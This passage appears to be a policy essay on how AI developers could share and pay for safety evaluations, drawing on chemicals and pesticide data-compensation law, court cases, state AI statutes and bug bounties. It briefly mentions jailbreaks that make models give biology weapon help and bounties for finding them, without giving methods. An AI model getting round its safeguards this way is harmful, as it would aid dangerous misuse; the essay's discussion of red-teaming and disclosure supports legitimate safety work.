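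The Act's definitions would not cover most AI safety evaluations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. An attempt to steal a model probably counts as a cybersecurity threat, but a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a virus probably doesn't, because nobody is attacking a computer system. A better set of biology questions fits the definition even less. The House bill would define AI and address its use in cybersecurity, but most safety evaluations would still fall outside the Act.

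An AI version of the 2015 Act should also allow a government exchange to reward contributors. The Act forbids this, which conflicts with the reciprocity that Kolt and colleagues propose. But under reciprocity, a small developer with nothing to offer might miss a serious warning. The exchange could send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve test suites and detailed methods for contributors.

### How chemicals law makes rivals share tests

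A firm that wants to sell one tonne or more of a chemical a year in the EU normally has to register it under a regulation called REACH. The registration needs safety data, and the tests can be expensive. Two firms selling the same substance need much the same data, so without sharing they would pay for the same tests twice and kill twice as many animals.

REACH therefore requires a newcomer to ask the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) whether anyone has already registered the substance. If a study on vertebrate animals exists, the newcomer may not repeat it and must ask the owner for access. It may also ask for access to other studies. Both sides must make every effort to agree on a cost that is fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. If the talks fail, ECHA can let the newcomer rely on the data once the newcomer shows that it has paid a share of the cost. ECHA looks at how hard each side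 tried to reach a deal, and leaves the two sides or a national court to settle the exact price.

Suppose company A pays €1.2 million for a package of studies, and other companies then register the same substance.

| Invented numbers | Newcomer pays | Refund to each earlier company | Net cost to each company so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registers alone | – | – | €1,200,000 |
| B and C join in year 1 | €400,000 each | €800,000 to A | €400,000 |
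| D joins in year 5 | €300,000 | €100,000 | €300,000 |
| E joins in year 8 | €240,000 | €60,000 | €240,000 |

D pays A, B and C €100,000 each, so all four companies end up paying €300,000. A 2016 EU regulation makes equal shares the default if the companies can't agree on another formula. A newcomer pays only for the data it needs, so if E sold small quantities and needed only a third of the package, its share would be €80,000. Twelve years after A submitted its study summaries, other companies can use them to register without paying.

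For 10 years after a company registers a new active ingredient under US pesticide law, nobody else may rely on its data without permission. Competitors can then use the data if they offer to pay, until 15 years after the company submitted it. If a company submits its data in 2025 and gets its registration in 2027, a competitor needs permission until 2037, must offer payment until 2040, and can rely on the data for free after that.

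If the two companies haven't agreed on a price 90 days after the offer, either can demand binding arbitration. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can register the competitor's product before the arbitration ends, and can cancel the registration if the competitor refuses to take part or to pay. A data owner that refuses to take part loses its right to compensation. Courts can overturn an award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.

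Under the same law, when the EPA requires more tests on a pesticide already on sale, the companies that sell it can produce one study together. A company that neither joins nor supplies its own data can have its registration suspended. This rule is probably the closest precedent for making several AI developers pay for a common test suite.

### The fight over price and secrecy

Pesticide companies have fought over the value of test data because the law gives arbitrators no formula. A data owner can ask for a share of the testing costs or a share of the competitor's gains from entering the market sooner. In an early case between Stauffer Chemical and PPG Industries, the arbitrators awarded Stauffer part of its testing costs and a royalty on PPG's sales.

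Companies also challenged the arbitration system, arguing that Congress had given private arbitrators a job that belonged to judges. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985). The EPA had originally set the compensation, but Congress gave the task to arbitrators in 1978, partly because the agency lacked the expertise to put a price on data.

In Europe, small firms complained that the companies leading a registration charged too much for access and didn't explain their bills. The 2016 regulation therefore made firms itemise the costs, separating administrative costs from testing costs, and agree how to refund earlier members when someone new joins. Itemised bills make overcharging easier to spot, although disputing a bill may still cost a small firm more than paying it.

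The main US case on secrecy is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. It argued that the EPA was taking its property without paying when the agency used the data to judge competitors' products or disclosed it to the public. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, but held that whether the government had taken them depended on what the law said when Monsanto handed over the data.

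| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law had told it | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A promise to protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could use and disclose it under stated rules | No |

For data submitted in the middle period, the Court refused to stop the EPA from using it, but Monsanto could seek compensation from the government. In the last period, Monsanto knew the rules and chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell its products. A government that wants to share safety data should therefore announce the rules before it collects any. If CAISI promised to keep developers' tests secret and Congress later ordered it to give the tests to competitors, the developers could demand compensation.

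AI developers might also have a stronger case than Monsanto under a new law, because they do not currently need a licence to sell a model in the US. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court said that selling ordinary produce, in this case raisins, was not a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return, and it described *Monsanto* as a ruling about permits to sell dangerous products. A developer could argue that its model is more like the raisins. The government would answer that frontier models are dangerous enough to justify requiring a permit, but Congress would first have to create that requirement.

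The biggest difference between chemicals and AI is that two companies can sell the same chemical but can't independently train the same model. A finding that a substance does not cause cancer applies to any company's supply of it, but if OpenAI shows that GPT-6.2 Astra won't help someone make a weapon, Anthropic still doesn't know whether Claude would. AI developers would have to share the test itself, and each would pay to run it on its own model. Compensation could cover only the cost of building the test and any expert help a rival needed to use it properly.

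A period of exclusive use would make no sense for AI safety tests. The pesticide rule rewards a company for developing a new product, and competitors can wait for access or run their own studies. But AI tests can become outdated quickly. UK AISI's Zero Energy range was solved in the year it was built, and a test that rivals could not use for 10 years would be useless long before they got access.

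The rules for settling disputes would transfer much better. In both chemicals systems, a newcomer can get access before anyone has fixed the final price. An AI scheme should do the same, because a developer about to release a model can't wait a year for an arbitrator to decide what a hacking test is worth.

### What AI law offers now

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents each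 year.

Unlike the cybersecurity Act, SB 53 does not limit how regulators can use the information companies share, so a report that reveals a violation could help the state's attorney general bring a case. A developer that voluntarily reports a faulty test or a near miss gets little in return.

The law also bars developers from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and can take it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections don't cover an engineer who sends a better test to a friend at a rival company, and the employer could treat that as theft of a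 trade secret.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it closer to California's SB 53. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law also covers former employees and individual contractors, whereas SB 53's special protection covers only certain employees.

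To test a safeguard, outside researchers have to try to break it, which a company's terms of service may forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow rules on disclosure, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters a lot in practice because a researcher with a suspended account can't finish the test, even if the company never sues.

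US law only partly protects these researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the policy doesn't bind private companies, and safety research unrelated to security may fall outside it. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new copyright exemption for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI, because it thought most of the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, weren't caused by the copyright rule in question. The EU's Code of Practice offers more protection, because its signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

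AI companies pay outsiders for individual discoveries mainly through bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that made GPT-5 answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which kept a dangerous prompt off the internet but also let OpenAI decide whether other developers would hear about it.

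A joint bounty could pay the researcher more and share the finding with more developers. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum each put in $25,000, they could offer $150,000 for a jailbreak that worked on several of their models, and all six would receive the details. They would have to agree on who fixes what before anyone publishes, but the Forum's sharing agreement already gives them a confidential channel.

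### Whether to pay developers for their tests

Data compensation would ease the free-rider problem by making each rival that uses a developer's test pay part of its cost, but the price would be hard to set. Suppose a hacking test costs $2 million to build, and a rival that borrows it launches a model two months earlier and earns an extra $40 million. The builder could ask for $1 million, which is half the cost, or for a much larger sum based on the rival's gain.

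Cost is a better basis for the price than profit because accountants can check it, while nobody can say with confidence how much of the $40 million came from the test. Arguing over a profit-based price would also reveal the rival's commercial plans, and such a price could let a leading developer take a share of the profit from everyone else's launches. But a cost-based price would let a wasteful developer charge more, so an arbitrator could cap the bill at what a competent outside tester would have charged to build the same test.

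The price should also fall as the test gets older. If a $2 million test loses half its value every six months, it is worth $500,000 after a year. A fourth developer joining then would pay a quarter of that, $125,000, instead of a quarter of the original cost, $500,000. Some developers would wait for the discount, but they would release models without the test in the meantime, and a regulator that considered the test important could reject the delay.

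A more basic objection is that companies should test dangerous products at their own expense and warn others without being paid. This is right for incidents and newly found dangers. If developers were paid for reporting accidents, the most careless would earn the most. Warnings about a dangerous flaw should also reach every developer that needs them, including any that refuse to pay.

Chemicals law requires companies to show that their products are safe, and a company is paid for its safety data only when a competitor uses the data to meet the same requirement. The competitor would have had to pay for tests anyway, and sharing lowers the cost. AI developers could split costs in the same way without weakening anyone's duty to test. Taxpayers would pay nothing unless a government wanted the test for its own use.

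Even fair prices could be too high for small companies. A start-up with $5 million, for example, might be unable to afford shares in ten test suites. Each company's payment could depend on its revenue, as long as the large developers agreed to cover the difference. Developers could also contribute something other than money. Felstead lists shared computing power for safety work as a form of cooperation that could help smaller labs. Expert time would be just as useful for a test that is hard to run.

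The harder problem is that rivals don't have to buy a developer's evaluation. A chemicals company pays for data because it can't register its product without them. US law doesn't require any particular evaluation before a developer releases a model, so a rival can decline to pay and run a cheaper, weaker test. The EU Code's promise of state-of-the-art evaluations creates some pressure, but the Code doesn't name a test that everyone must use. Compensation would therefore work best after a regulator or standards body had adopted one developer's test. Other developers would then need that test, and its builder could fairly ask them to share the cost.

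A developer that built a test would have an unfair advantage on it because it would already know the questions. An independent evaluator could write new questions to the same design, run them on every developer's model and add the extra cost to the shared bill. The developer that built the original test would recover most of what it spent, but would have to pass a version its staff had not seen.
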